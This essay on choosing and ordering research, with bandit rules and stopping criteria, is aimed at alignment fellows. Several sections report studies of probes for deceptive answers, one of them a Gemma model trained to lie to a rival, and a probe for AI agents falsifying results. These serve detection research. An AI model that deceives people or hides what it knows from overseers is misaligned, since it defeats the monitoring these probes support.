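A large funder can produce the best division in the table directly. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tries to equalise marginal returns by moving money until the last dollar does as much good in one area as in another. Individual researchers can reach that division only if they know where everyone else is working. For them, an up-to-date survey of who is doing what may be more useful than another ranking of priorities.

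### How experts draw up priority lists

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries helped revise a consensus document on research priorities at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore. An earlier meeting had produced the document in 2025. The writers began with an international report and other lists of priorities, circulated a draft, and revised it over several rounds to reflect what participants broadly agreed on.

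The result sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Nobody scored the topics against each other, and the writers acknowledge that contributors disagree about their order. Because nobody objects to adding a topic, a process like this tends to produce a broad list.

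Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did score their options, which were projects to protect AI systems from theft and attack and to limit the harm that AI can do to security elsewhere. They drew up 60 projects after interviewing five experts. Fourteen experts at a workshop then proposed more and rated the importance of each, and the final list had 68. Seven others estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts. The team combined the answers as

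cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This restates importance, tractability and neglectedness. The 1 stands for the new project, which the team expects to contribute as much as each existing project.

The two rankings are very different. Only one project, a way to audit the security of AI companies and their systems, made the top ten on both measures. Rules for how AI agents may interact with the outside world came third for importance, with a score of 46, but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. A public library of security guidance scored 8.75 for importance and came first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29.

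The order within the importance list means little. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. With 14 raters, one rater changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 6.4 points. Only 11.7 points separated first place from tenth, so two such changes could move a project from tenth place to first. Several contributors disclosed that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and would benefit from some of the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked whether this had influenced the results.

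The cost-effectiveness list can go out of date as soon as readers act on it. If nobody had started a library of security guidance, the first group to start one would halve its score for the next group, moving it from first place to third. Ten fellows who read the list in the same week could all start the same project.

Individual researchers can use such lists mainly to learn what experts think matters and to notice problems they have overlooked. Most entries, such as a national strategy for deterring the theft of AI models, are far too large for one person. The lists are also little help in choosing between projects of a suitable size. The Singapore document gives priority to tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which supports the fellow's probe project. It also calls for more careful selection of training data, although mainly to remove dangerous knowledge and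 abusive images. Both of the fellow's ideas have some connection to the list, but the fellow still has to find out which would work.

### Who should set priorities, and how often

Funders, heads of institutes and team leads should do most of the priority analysis, because their choices commit many people. They can copy GiveWell's practice of deciding in advance how long to spend on it, and they should publish their assumptions so that others can find mistakes. Junior researchers should mostly borrow their conclusions. They can use them to rule out weak topics, then choose among the rest based on personal fit, mentorship and pilot projects.

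How often to repeat the analysis depends on how quickly priorities go out of date. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, favours deliberate commitments of several years to a cause. Agendas within a cause can change faster. Suppose each review takes c person-weeks, including the time people lose in changing direction. Between reviews, the value a team loses each week by following old priorities grows by g person-weeks every week. If the team holds a review every T weeks, its average weekly loss is

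c/T + gT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2c/g).

Suppose a 20-person team's work would be worth 10% less after a year without a review of its priorities. If a review takes two people two weeks and everyone then loses a week adjusting, the team should do one about every 35 weeks. A lone researcher who can do the review in a day should repeat it about every 14 weeks, so a MATS fellow needs to do it only once, at the start. The 10% is a guess, but the interval shrinks only with its square root, so doubling it to 20% would shorten the team's interval to about 25 weeks.

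A team should reopen the question early only if something happens that could change the answer, such as an experiment contradicting one of the agenda's assumptions or another group finishing the same work.

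## Choosing the first experiments within a project

A fellow who has chosen a project still has to decide which part to try first. Most projects have several parts that must all work, such as the intermediate results in a proof, or the data, training and evaluation in an experiment. If one part turns out to be impossible, most of the time spent on the others is wasted. Steinhardt's essay *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), which Perez recommends to new alignment researchers, explains how to waste less time this way.

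Steinhardt used to do the easiest parts of a project first, which is tempting because it gives a warm-up and some early progress. But he often finished them all and then found an obstacle in the hard part that ruined the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realise that it was not flexible enough for realistic uses. He then had to rethink the project rather than just replace the hard part, and the finished parts had no place in the new version. A reader of a forum post linking to the essay suspects that people also avoid, without quite noticing, the part where they might learn that they are doing the wrong thing.

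Steinhardt's rule is to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", which means favouring parts of a project that are likely to fail and parts that give a quick answer. Doing the hardest part first can conflict with this, because "hard" can mean slow to finish rather than likely to fail. Suppose a proof needs a tricky calculation that takes 12 hours and works 90% of the time, and an unfamiliar step that takes two hours and works 65% of the time. A researcher who starts with the calculation will spend 13.8 hours on average before finishing both or failing at one. Starting with the unfamiliar step reduces this to 9.8 hours.

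He reports that he made little progress for over a year before working this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. That is one person's record, and he says other changes helped too.

### When a failure becomes visible

Steinhardt's main example has an easy task, with a 90% chance of success in 30 minutes, and a hard task, with a 40% chance of success in four hours. Both must succeed. He works out the best order in two ways and gets opposite answers.

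Suppose first that a failure shows only at the end of a task. If the researcher starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and they can skip the 240-minute hard task, which saves 24 minutes on average. If they start with the hard task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and they can skip the 30-minute easy task, which saves 18 minutes on average. The easy task should therefore go first, though the order would reverse if the hard task took only 120 minutes or the easy one had a 95% chance of success.

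Now suppose that a failure can show at any moment, and is as likely to show in one minute of the task as in the next. A task that takes time T and succeeds with probability p then has a constant failure rate

λ = ln(1/p) / T

because the chance of getting through the whole task without a failure, e^(−λT), has to equal p. The rate is 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first.

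| Average minutes | Failure shows only at the end | Failure can show at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, once started | 30 | 28 |
| Hard task, once started | 240 | 157 |
| Whole project, easy task first | 246 | 170 |
| Whole project, hard task first | 252 | 169 |

The order depends on the assumption because it changes how long the hard task takes to fail. A researcher who can stop as soon as a problem appears will usually abandon the hard task partway through, so it takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240. The easy task rarely fails, so its average time hardly changes.

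In this example, the order of the tasks matters much less than when failures become visible. Choosing the right order saves six minutes in one case and about one minute in the other, while seeing failures as they arise saves more than an hour. Most real tasks fall between the two cases. A training run that gives no usable result until it finishes is close to one extreme, and a proof in which obstacles turn up along the way is close to the other. Before ordering the tasks, a researcher should ask whether any of them could be made to fail sooner.

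### Sorting any number of tasks

When tasks are independent, must all succeed, and show failure only at the end, the best order is decreasing (1 − p)/T, the chance of failure divided by the time the task takes. Steinhardt mistakenly thinks that this calculation becomes intractable with more than two tasks, because the researcher would have to compare every possible order. There are 24 orders for four tasks and 3.6 million for ten, but the researcher only has to calculate one ratio per task and sort them.

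To prove it, take two neighbouring tasks, A and B. Swapping them affects neither the time spent on earlier tasks nor the chance of reaching later ones, so A should go before B exactly when

T_A + p_A T_B < T_B + p_B T_A, which rearranges to (1 − p_A)/T_A > (1 − p_B)/T_B.

Any order that isn't sorted this way has two adjacent experiments in the wrong order, and swapping them saves time, so the sorted order is best.

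The same proof works when failures appear earlier, if T is replaced by the average time a task takes once started. With a constant failure rate λ, that average is (1 − p)/λ, so the ratio to sort by is λ. Steinhardt's two methods therefore use the same rule with different assumptions about when failures appear.

Engineers have used the rule for decades to decide what order to test equipment in. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives it as the solution for any system that works only if all its components do, and *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) applies it to factory goods that must pass every inspection. *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems under Imperfect Testing* (Reller, 1987) explains that the idea is to start with the test that has the best chance, per unit of cost, of ending the testing.

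### When sorting is not enough

Research tasks often need the output of earlier ones. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) studies projects in which any failure ends the project and some activities must wait for others. It proves that finding the most valuable schedule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large project. A short program can still check every order for a small project, since five tasks have at most 120.

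Sorting tasks one by one can go badly wrong in such projects. Suppose a day of set-up never fails, but is needed for a one-day experiment that fails 60% of the time. Judged alone, the set-up has a ratio of zero and would come last. The researcher should instead treat the pair as a single two-day task. Its ratio is 0.3 per day, so it should come before a one-day task that fails 20% of the time.

Tasks may also fail for the same reason, in which case each result should change the estimates for the rest. For a job that runs overnight, T should include only the time it holds up the project.

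The rule also assumes that a failure ends the project, but researchers often redesign the project and carry on. In that case, 1 − p should be the chance of a failure they can't work around. A task whose result could change the design of the others should move earlier, since the researcher might otherwise have to do them twice. Coolen, Wei and colleagues, in *Project Scheduling with Modular Project Completion on a Bottleneck Resource*, divide research projects into modules that each succeed if any one of their activities does. For alternatives like these, Ünlüyurt's review gives the rule of first trying whatever has the highest chance of success, rather than failure, per unit of time. A one-day method with a 20% chance of success should therefore come before a five-day method with a 30% chance.

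### De-risking

De-risking a part of a project means finding out with little work whether it can succeed before doing it in full. Steinhardt calls it indispensable to de-risk every part as far as possible before carrying out the plan. Suppose a researcher has to prepare a large dataset and then train a model on it. Both steps are slow, and either could fail. The researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read some and compute a few statistics, which will often show whether the dataset is suitable.

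A ceiling is an estimate of the best result that a method could reach. Researchers can estimate it by building the system with a cheating version of a difficult component, such as one that looks up the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, perfecting that component will not fix it. When the component is the main uncertainty, Steinhardt advises building it properly and cheating on everything else. A baseline is the result of a simple existing method, and complicated methods often fail to beat it.

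In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured both baselines and ceilings for probes that detect deceptive answers. They trained each probe on the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B model under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

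| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline: standard instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Ceiling: best instructions for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 on average |
| Ceiling: probe trained on examples from the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

A researcher who hoped to reach 0.9 by rewording the instructions could probably drop the plan, since even the best wording, chosen with hindsight, scores well below that. The last row suggests that the model's activity contains enough information to separate the answers, although a probe trained this way might rely on quirks of each dataset.

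Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, applies Steinhardt's rule to getting a model to do something new. He starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to existing models in a chat window. If that isn't enough, he adds worked examples to the prompt, then tries best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers and a scorer picks one. Fine-tuning comes next, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a higher score, is generally a last resort. Best-of-N sampling can stand in for reinforcement learning because it shows what highly scored answers look like without any training, so researchers can quickly spot a mistake in the scoring.

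Theorists de-risk proofs with counterexamples and simulations. If a proof is meant to go from A to B and then from B to C, a case where A is true but B is false rules out that route, though C may still follow from A another way. A counterexample to a different statement can be as useful, because an argument must contain an error if it would work equally well under another assumption for which the conclusion is false. Steinhardt also recommends simulating a claim before trying to prove it, in case it is false.

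### What one failed attempt shows

Steinhardt thinks a failed experiment has usually tested something like 0.1% of the ways to implement an approach, though people tend to conclude that the approach itself didn't work. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound approach works in one implementation out of five. One failure lowers the chance that it is sound only to 44%, and five unrelated failures lower it to 25%. A good ceiling can be a far more informative test. If a sound approach would pass it nine times out of ten, a single failure lowers the chance to 9%.

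Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an extreme example. He rewarded a Gemma model for telling a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and giving the wrong number to a rival. He then trained a probe to read the true number from the model's activity, using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe had an AUC of 0.006, so it was almost always backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity, and a probe trained only on ally conversations also scored 1.000 when it read an earlier layer. The true number was therefore still readable, although the first result alone could easily suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

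The failed probe's training examples were the problem. With an ally, the true number and the number the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. The better probe's result shows that this failure was no evidence that the model had stopped representing the true number. It doesn't show that probes can find the truth in general, because the better probe also had about twice as many examples, some of them labelled lies, and the prompt stated the secret number.

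Failures are also weaker evidence when the attempts are similar. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 3%. Ten failures at ten layers with the same instructions are therefore little more informative than one. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, probes using the standard instructions scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while probes using instructions about pressure scored 0.697.

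Steinhardt recommends asking why an attempt failed, in order to rule out every other attempt that would fail for the same reason. If a project has three interacting steps and ten ways of doing each, there are 1,000 combinations to try, and only an argument about a whole approach can rule out hundreds of them at once.

The sorting rule can help find why an experiment failed. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) proves that when a system has exactly one fault, the fastest way to find it, on average, is to check components in decreasing order of their chance of being faulty divided by the time needed to check them. Suppose a probe fails and there is a 30% chance of a bug that takes ten minutes to check, a 20% chance of bad labels that take an hour to check, and a 50% chance that the model's activity contains no signal, which would take two days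 to establish. The researcher should check for the bug first, then the labels, and then the missing signal, even though the missing signal is the most likely cause.

One reader of Perez's tips doubts that this kind of diagnosis suits deep learning. He thinks that abstract ideas in the field are hard or even impossible to falsify, that researchers learn little about the next idea from one failure, and that they do better to try many distinct approaches quickly until something works. That is good advice when each attempt takes an afternoon and nobody can say why the last one failed. But the ceilings for deception probes suggest that he is too pessimistic about ruling ideas out, at least when researchers can state an idea precisely enough to measure how well it could work at best.

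### A detector for deceptive answers

Suppose another MATS fellow wants to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags deceptive answers. The project has four parts, and the fellow guesses how likely each is to work and how many days it will take.

| Part | What has to work | Chance of success | Days | (1 − p)/T | ln(1/p)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Collect 2,000 answers and reliably label each as deceptive or honest | 60% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
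| Signal | Train a probe that separates the two | 90% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transfer | Make it work on kinds of deception it was not trained on | 40% | 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| False alarms | Catch half of deceptive answers while flagging at most 1% of honest ones | 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Both versions of the rule give the same order: false alarms, transfer, labels, signal. If failures show only at the end, the fellow would spend an average of 5.7 days in this order before finishing or hitting a failure, compared with 8.9 days when going from the most likely part to the least likely. The guesses are rough, but the ratio for false alarms is about twice the next highest, so moderate errors would not change which part comes first.

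The fellow can't work in that order because testing for false alarms requires a probe, and training a probe requires labels. Doing the labels and the signal first, as the project requires, takes 8.6 days on average. Pilots can avoid most of this constraint by using existing labels from public datasets, some of which were made by instructing a model to lie.

| Pilot | Hours | Chance that it stops the project | Chance per hour |
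|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: think through 20 borderline cases | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Signal: train a quick probe on a public dataset | 3 | 5% | 0.02 |
| False alarms: run the quick probe on 2,000 ordinary answers | 4 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Transfer: run the quick probe on other public datasets | 6 | 45% | 0.08 |

The hour of thought comes first. The signal pilot comes second despite its low ratio, because the last two steps need the quick probe. Testing for false alarms comes third, and testing for transfer comes last. The figures assume that the pilots catch between half and four-fifths of the parts that would fail, and never reject a part that would work.

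The pilots take nine hours on average, because the fellow stops at the first bad result. A quarter of such projects would pass all four pilots, and those would have a 43% chance of success instead of 11%. Counting the full work on projects that pass, the fellow would spend an average of 3.9 days per project instead of 8.6. With a steady supply of equally risky projects, the fellow would have one success every 36 working days instead of every 80. If each pilot also wrongly rejected a tenth of the parts that would have worked, successes would come every 41 days, about twice as often as without pilots.

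In the first hour, the fellow writes out 20 planned examples and asks whether each is really deception. This can replace a week of collecting labels and the training runs that would follow. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three reasons to doubt that an example is deception. The model may be following a trained reflex, like one fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice. It may be playing a role that the prompt gave it. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so that its false answer is honest. If nearly all the planned examples tell a model to play a liar, training runs on them won't show whether the detector would catch a model that deceives people for its own ends.

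The fellow should also ask what else the labels might track. In Jayabahu's game, anyone who wrote the true number beside the expected answer for ten training examples would have seen that the two always matched. Distinguishing a reflex from a strategy usually requires changing the prompt and watching how the model responds, so thinking won't settle every case, but the fellow can use the hour to identify which cases need that experiment. The hour may also lead the fellow to a narrower goal, such as detecting statements that the model itself takes to be false, though Smith and colleagues expect similar difficulties there.

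A few minutes of arithmetic can also test the false-alarm target. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that exactly meets the target will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. If nobody has time to check that many, the fellow needs a stricter target, which may be much harder to meet. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It caught 57% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, but only 19% when it allowed them on 1%.

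The limit also determines how large the pilot must be. Perez suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 examples, or even 300, to get results faster. But with 300 honest answers, false-alarm rates of 1% and 2% produce about three and six false alarms, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000, they produce about 20 and 40, which are easier to tell apart. Ordinary conversations are easy to find and mostly honest, so the larger test should add little to the four hours.

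## Running several projects and deciding when to drop one

The next decision is easy when a pilot fails outright, but more often a project partly works. For example, a probe might do well on one dataset and badly on another, while the researcher has two other ideas they haven't tried. They then have to decide every few days whether to continue the project or switch to one of the alternatives.

### The bandit problem

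Mathematicians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull wins or loses money and gives the gambler some information about that machine. Exploiting means playing the machine with the best record so far, and exploring means playing one whose record is still too short to trust. A gambler who only exploits may never go back to the best machine if it lost on the first two pulls.

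One popular solution is an upper-confidence-bound rule called UCB1, which gives each option extra credit for being little known. When results range from 0 to 1, an option's score is

average result so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is how often the gambler has tried that option and N is the number of tries across all options. The gambler tries everything once, then always takes the option with the highest score.

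Suppose a researcher has tried a familiar method ten times, with an average result of 0.5, and a newer method twice, with an average of 0.3. The familiar method scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 10), or 1.20. The newer one scores 0.3 + √(2 ln 12 / 2), or 1.88, so the researcher tries it next despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.3, the newer method gets five trials in a row before the familiar one scores higher.

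A fellow has a deadline, which UCB1 doesn't account for. Suppose the current method yields 1 unit of useful results a week, and an untried method has a 20% chance of yielding 2 units a week and otherwise yields nothing. A one-week trial shows whether the new method works. On average, the trial loses 0.6 units in its own week and gains 0.2 in every week after that, so it is worth running only if more than four weeks remain when it starts. Most exploring should therefore happen early.

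### What structural biology labs did

Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* studied how real laboratories handle this tradeoff. The US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015 on labs that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each protein was a project, and each attempt to find its shape was a trial with several steps, where failure at any step meant starting again. The labs ran 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed. An earlier version of the study, *Exploit or Explore?* (2022), reported that 71% of the proteins got only one trial. At the other extreme, one lab tried a single protein 1,465 times.

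From 2005 the labs used machine learning on their shared records to predict which proteins would succeed, but they followed no formal rule to choose among them. Zhuo compared the daily choices of the four largest labs with ten possible rules. The best match was a version of UCB1 that also marked down proteins the lab had not worked on for a long time. On choices Zhuo had not used for fitting, this rule gave an average probability of 73–87% to the trials the labs ran and less than 1% to the others.

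To test whether the labs could have done better, Zhuo simulated 2005–2015 again under other rules, valuing results by the priorities that each lab's choices implied. The table gives each rule's total as a percentage of the simulated total under the lab's own estimated rule.

| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial for every new protein, then the current favourite | 128 | 57 | 54 | 63 |
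| Thompson sampling, which picks by a random draw from current beliefs | 121 | 71 | 74 | 54 |
| Gittins index, which is optimal for some simple bandit problems | 110 | 58 | 63 | 6 |
| Always the current favourite | 125 | 29 | 35 | −3 |

The California lab could have gained 28% from a simple change of rule, but none of these rules would have helped the other three labs. Zhuo writes that always picking the favourite consistently underperformed. It was never the best rule, but in California it still beat the lab's own rule by 25%. The New York figures are the least reliable, because more than half of that lab's successful trials had missing or jumbled dates.

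Picking the favourite does very well when the estimates are good. With perfect information about each protein's chance of success, it would have earned 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as the lab's own rule at the three labs with better records. Zhuo then added random errors to this information. With errors half as large as those in the main simulations, the advantage shrank to 8% in Illinois and 5% in New Jersey. With errors seven-tenths as large, picking the favourite did worse than the lab's own rule in both places, though the result in California hardly changed. So part of the poor showing in the table for picking the favourite probably comes from noisy estimates rather than from a lack of exploration.

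The low agreement in TASTE suggests that an alignment team that always backs its current favourite is relying on a weak signal.

The study is a limited guide. It covers only four labs, so Zhuo cannot explain why a rule that suited California would have failed elsewhere. The simulated results come from a model fitted to the same trials, and the health institutes, rather than the labs, controlled which proteins were available.

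Alignment labs differ from the protein labs in ways that make a formula like UCB1 hard to apply to whole projects. The four protein labs each ran between 23 and 65 trials a day, while an alignment fellow whose trials take two days each gets 30 in a whole fellowship. A protein trial either produced a structure or didn't, and a near miss didn't make the next attempt easier, whereas each week on an alignment project usually builds on the last. The protein labs could also see one another's failures in a shared database, and their funder told them what counted as valuable. Alignment researchers have no comparable record and often disagree about what a result is worth.

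The formula works best when one script can score many prompts, probes or training settings in the same way. For whole projects, researchers can still copy the labs' habit of giving every serious option one short trial before running a tenth trial of a familiar one.

### Testing in parallel or in sequence

A bandit rule usually picks one option at a time, but a team can also try several at once. The economist Richard Nelson studied this approach for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system.

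Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject gave the example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, then finish a good one if there is one.

Scherer (2011) pointed out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that Nelson had left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, stop work on it if the design was poor, and only then build another. The last row of the table shows this approach with a limit of three prototypes.

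| Strategy | Average cost ($ million) | Average months | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the extra $10 million often avoids a $100 million development. Building prototypes in sequence costs least but takes longest, so it is the best of these four strategies when a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Building three at once is best when a month's delay costs more than about $0.65 million, and building two at once is best in between.

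A team can also combine parallel and sequential work. In one of Scherer's examples, each approach has a 5% chance of success and the team wants a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with 6 approaches in the first period and builds up to 17 in the last, since an early success makes the later approaches unnecessary. Sequential work becomes more attractive if the team learns something from each result about the next approach, and parallel work does if a second success would also be valuable.

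Researchers face the same choice on a smaller scale when they plan tests within a project. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, considered a designer with several candidate solutions, exactly one of which is right. The designer has more reason to test them in sequence when tests are expensive, because a success saves the cost of the remaining tests, and more reason to test them in parallel when tests are slow.

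Testing ten equally likely fixes for a broken training method one at a time, with an overnight run for each, takes 5.5 runs and 5.5 days on average. Testing all ten together takes ten runs and one day, and testing them in batches of five takes 7.5 runs and 1.5 days on average. In the table, a day costs $250, which is the fellow's stipend divided by 60 working days.

| Cost of one run | One at a time | Two batches of five | All at once |
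|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,485 | $525 | $450 |
| $1,000 | $6,875 | $7,875 | $10,250 |

If each run costs $20, the fellow should start all ten this evening, but at $1,000 each it is better to run one, read the result, and think before starting the next. This calculation assumes that the fellow has nothing else to do while waiting. With a second project to fill that time, the fellow loses less by waiting, which favours running experiments one at a time on both projects.

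In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues concluded that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, since each result teaches the designer less. In the abstract of the published version, they concluded that imperfect tests make it less attractive. One reason to prefer the published conclusion is that noisy tests need repeating, and a designer who waits for the first results can choose to repeat only the promising ones.

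### Staged funding

Funders can pause between tests too, by releasing money in stages and reviewing each project before the next payment. Companies have long narrowed their options this way. According to Scherer, DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and continued work on five.

Imagine a funder with ten projects that would cost £450,000 each, two of which would succeed. Funding all ten in full costs £2.25 million per success. Suppose the funder instead reviews each project after spending £100,000 on it, and the review stops 70% of the projects that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. The cost falls to £1.37 million per success. But if the review stopped half of the projects that would succeed, the cost would be £2.19 million, hardly better than with no review.

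A review is worth holding when most of the money is still unspent and the early results separate good projects from bad ones. If the next experiment would take a week and the review would take three, the team should run the experiment. Theoretical work such as ARC's may have little to show at an early review even if it is sound, so it needs more time between reviews.

### How long to persist

A researcher without a reviewer has to decide alone when to drop a project. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, to estimate how people make that decision. The Task Force's archives record every revision of every proposal, including the abandoned ones, which most records of research leave out.

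Their model has two kinds of idea. A bad idea never wins agreement, while a good one has the same chance b of a breakthrough at each revision. If p is the chance at the start that the idea is good, then after t revisions without a breakthrough it is

p(1 − b)ᵗ / [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)ᵗ]

Ganglmair and colleagues estimated from 14,444 proposals that p was 59% and b was 17%. With those figures, five failures lower the chance that an idea is good to 36%, and ten lower it to 18%. Only 31% of the good ideas were eventually published, because teams gave up on the rest. Stopping may still have been right, since the teams had other uses for their time. Other versions of the model gave estimates from 32% to 75% for p and from 10% to 35% for b, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

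By this formula, a team should stop when the chance that the next attempt succeeds, multiplied by the value of success, falls below the effort the attempt takes. If success is worth the effort of 20 attempts, a team with those estimates should stop after seven failures. The next table shows what happens to teams that start with the wrong belief about p when its true value is 59%.

| Belief at the start that the idea is good | Failures before stopping | Average net gain, in attempts |
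|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never starts | 0 |
| 38% | 3 | 2.3 |
| 59% (correct) | 7 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 13 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 21 | −0.4 |

Moderate optimism and moderate pessimism do similar damage here. Extreme optimism is worse than extreme pessimism, because a team that won't stop can lose much more than the gains it would have missed by never starting. Ganglmair and colleagues also found in their own simulations that overconfidence did more damage than pessimism.

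Faster feedback helps teams stop sooner. If b were 35% instead of 17%, five failures would lower the chance from 59% to 14%. Estimated b was higher for proposals that drew more emails and for those from larger and more experienced teams, but this doesn't prove that attention or experience sped up the learning.

How funders pay also affects persistence. Ganglmair and colleagues used simulations to compare a subsidy for every revision with a prize for success, using the same total budget. The subsidy produced more output, but it also kept teams working on bad ideas because it did not shrink as their hopes fell. An alignment grant tied to one project has a similar effect, unlike a stipend that lets a fellow change projects.

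### When the problem might just be hard

Unlike a team in that model, alignment researchers often don't know how quickly a good idea would produce results. When an attempt fails, the approach may be wrong, or it may be sound and the problem harder than they thought. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out what to do in this case.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A two-week attempt with a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. Devising a new approach takes another two weeks.

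| | After one approach fails | After two different approaches fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the original approach is sound | 33% | 36% |
| Chance that retrying the original approach succeeds | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| Chance that a new approach succeeds | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| The same, per two weeks of work | 11.0% | 9.6% |

After one failure, a new approach offers slightly more per week of work than a retry. If the new approach also fails, retrying the original becomes the better option. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the original approach.

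Wu proves that this back-and-forth is the best policy in a more general model. If the difficulty is known, the solver gives each approach a fixed amount of effort and never returns to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the solver works on one approach for a while, gives a new one the same amount of effort, then works on both before inventing a third. As failures accumulate, the solver puts more effort into each approach before inventing another.

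Wu's solver never stops inventing approaches as long as hard problems are solvable, but it has only one problem to work on. A researcher can switch to a different problem, and should when it offers more. The model still gives a reason to keep notes on abandoned approaches. During the Second World War, the US authorities backed several methods of making material for an atomic bomb, and which methods seemed more promising changed several times. They cancelled their centrifuge plant in November 1942 because the method had proved intractable, but according to Scherer, it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. The centrifuge was a sound approach to a hard problem, though dropping it may still have been right for a project in a hurry.

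### Questions that are too narrow

A researcher who drops anything slow will drift towards small, safe questions. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, argue that researchers left to themselves already choose overly narrow questions and fail too often.

Their model places questions along a line, where neighbouring questions have similar answers. Beyond the last known answer, uncertainty (measured as variance) grows in proportion to distance. Between two known answers, uncertainty is smaller because researchers can reason from both sides. A question two steps past the last known answer has a variance of 2. If somebody has answered the question four steps out, the variance at two steps falls to 1. Later researchers can then fill the gap with less effort and fewer failures. Whoever answered the distant question gets no credit for that help, so too few people attempt distant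 questions.

A comparable case in alignment would be a team that knows how a training method affects small models. Testing the method on a slightly larger model is a safe choice. Testing it on a far larger one is more expensive and may be of little immediate use, but it would help everyone who later studies the sizes in between. Carnehl and Schneider find that such "moonshots" are worth funding if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Their argument is purely theoretical, but it suggests that funders should give a few distant projects longer time limits than the rest, since few fellows are in a position to take one on.

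### A stopping rule

A researcher can write down a rule before starting, while giving up is still painless.

1. **Fix a budget.** Decide how many days or attempts the project gets before you review it. Allow more if success would be worth a great deal, and less if a sound idea should show itself quickly.
2. **Name the result that would justify more.** Choose one that a sound idea would usually reach and a flawed one seldom would. Suppose the idea has a 40% chance of being sound, and 70% of sound ideas but only 10% of flawed ones would pass. Passing then raises the chance to 82%, and failing lowers it to 18%.
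3. **Check for sunk costs.** When the budget runs out, ask whether you would take the project on today if a colleague handed it to you in its present state. The weeks already spent don't count, but the working code does. If one more week would finish a result worth 3 units, do that before starting a four-week project worth 8, because it earns more per week.
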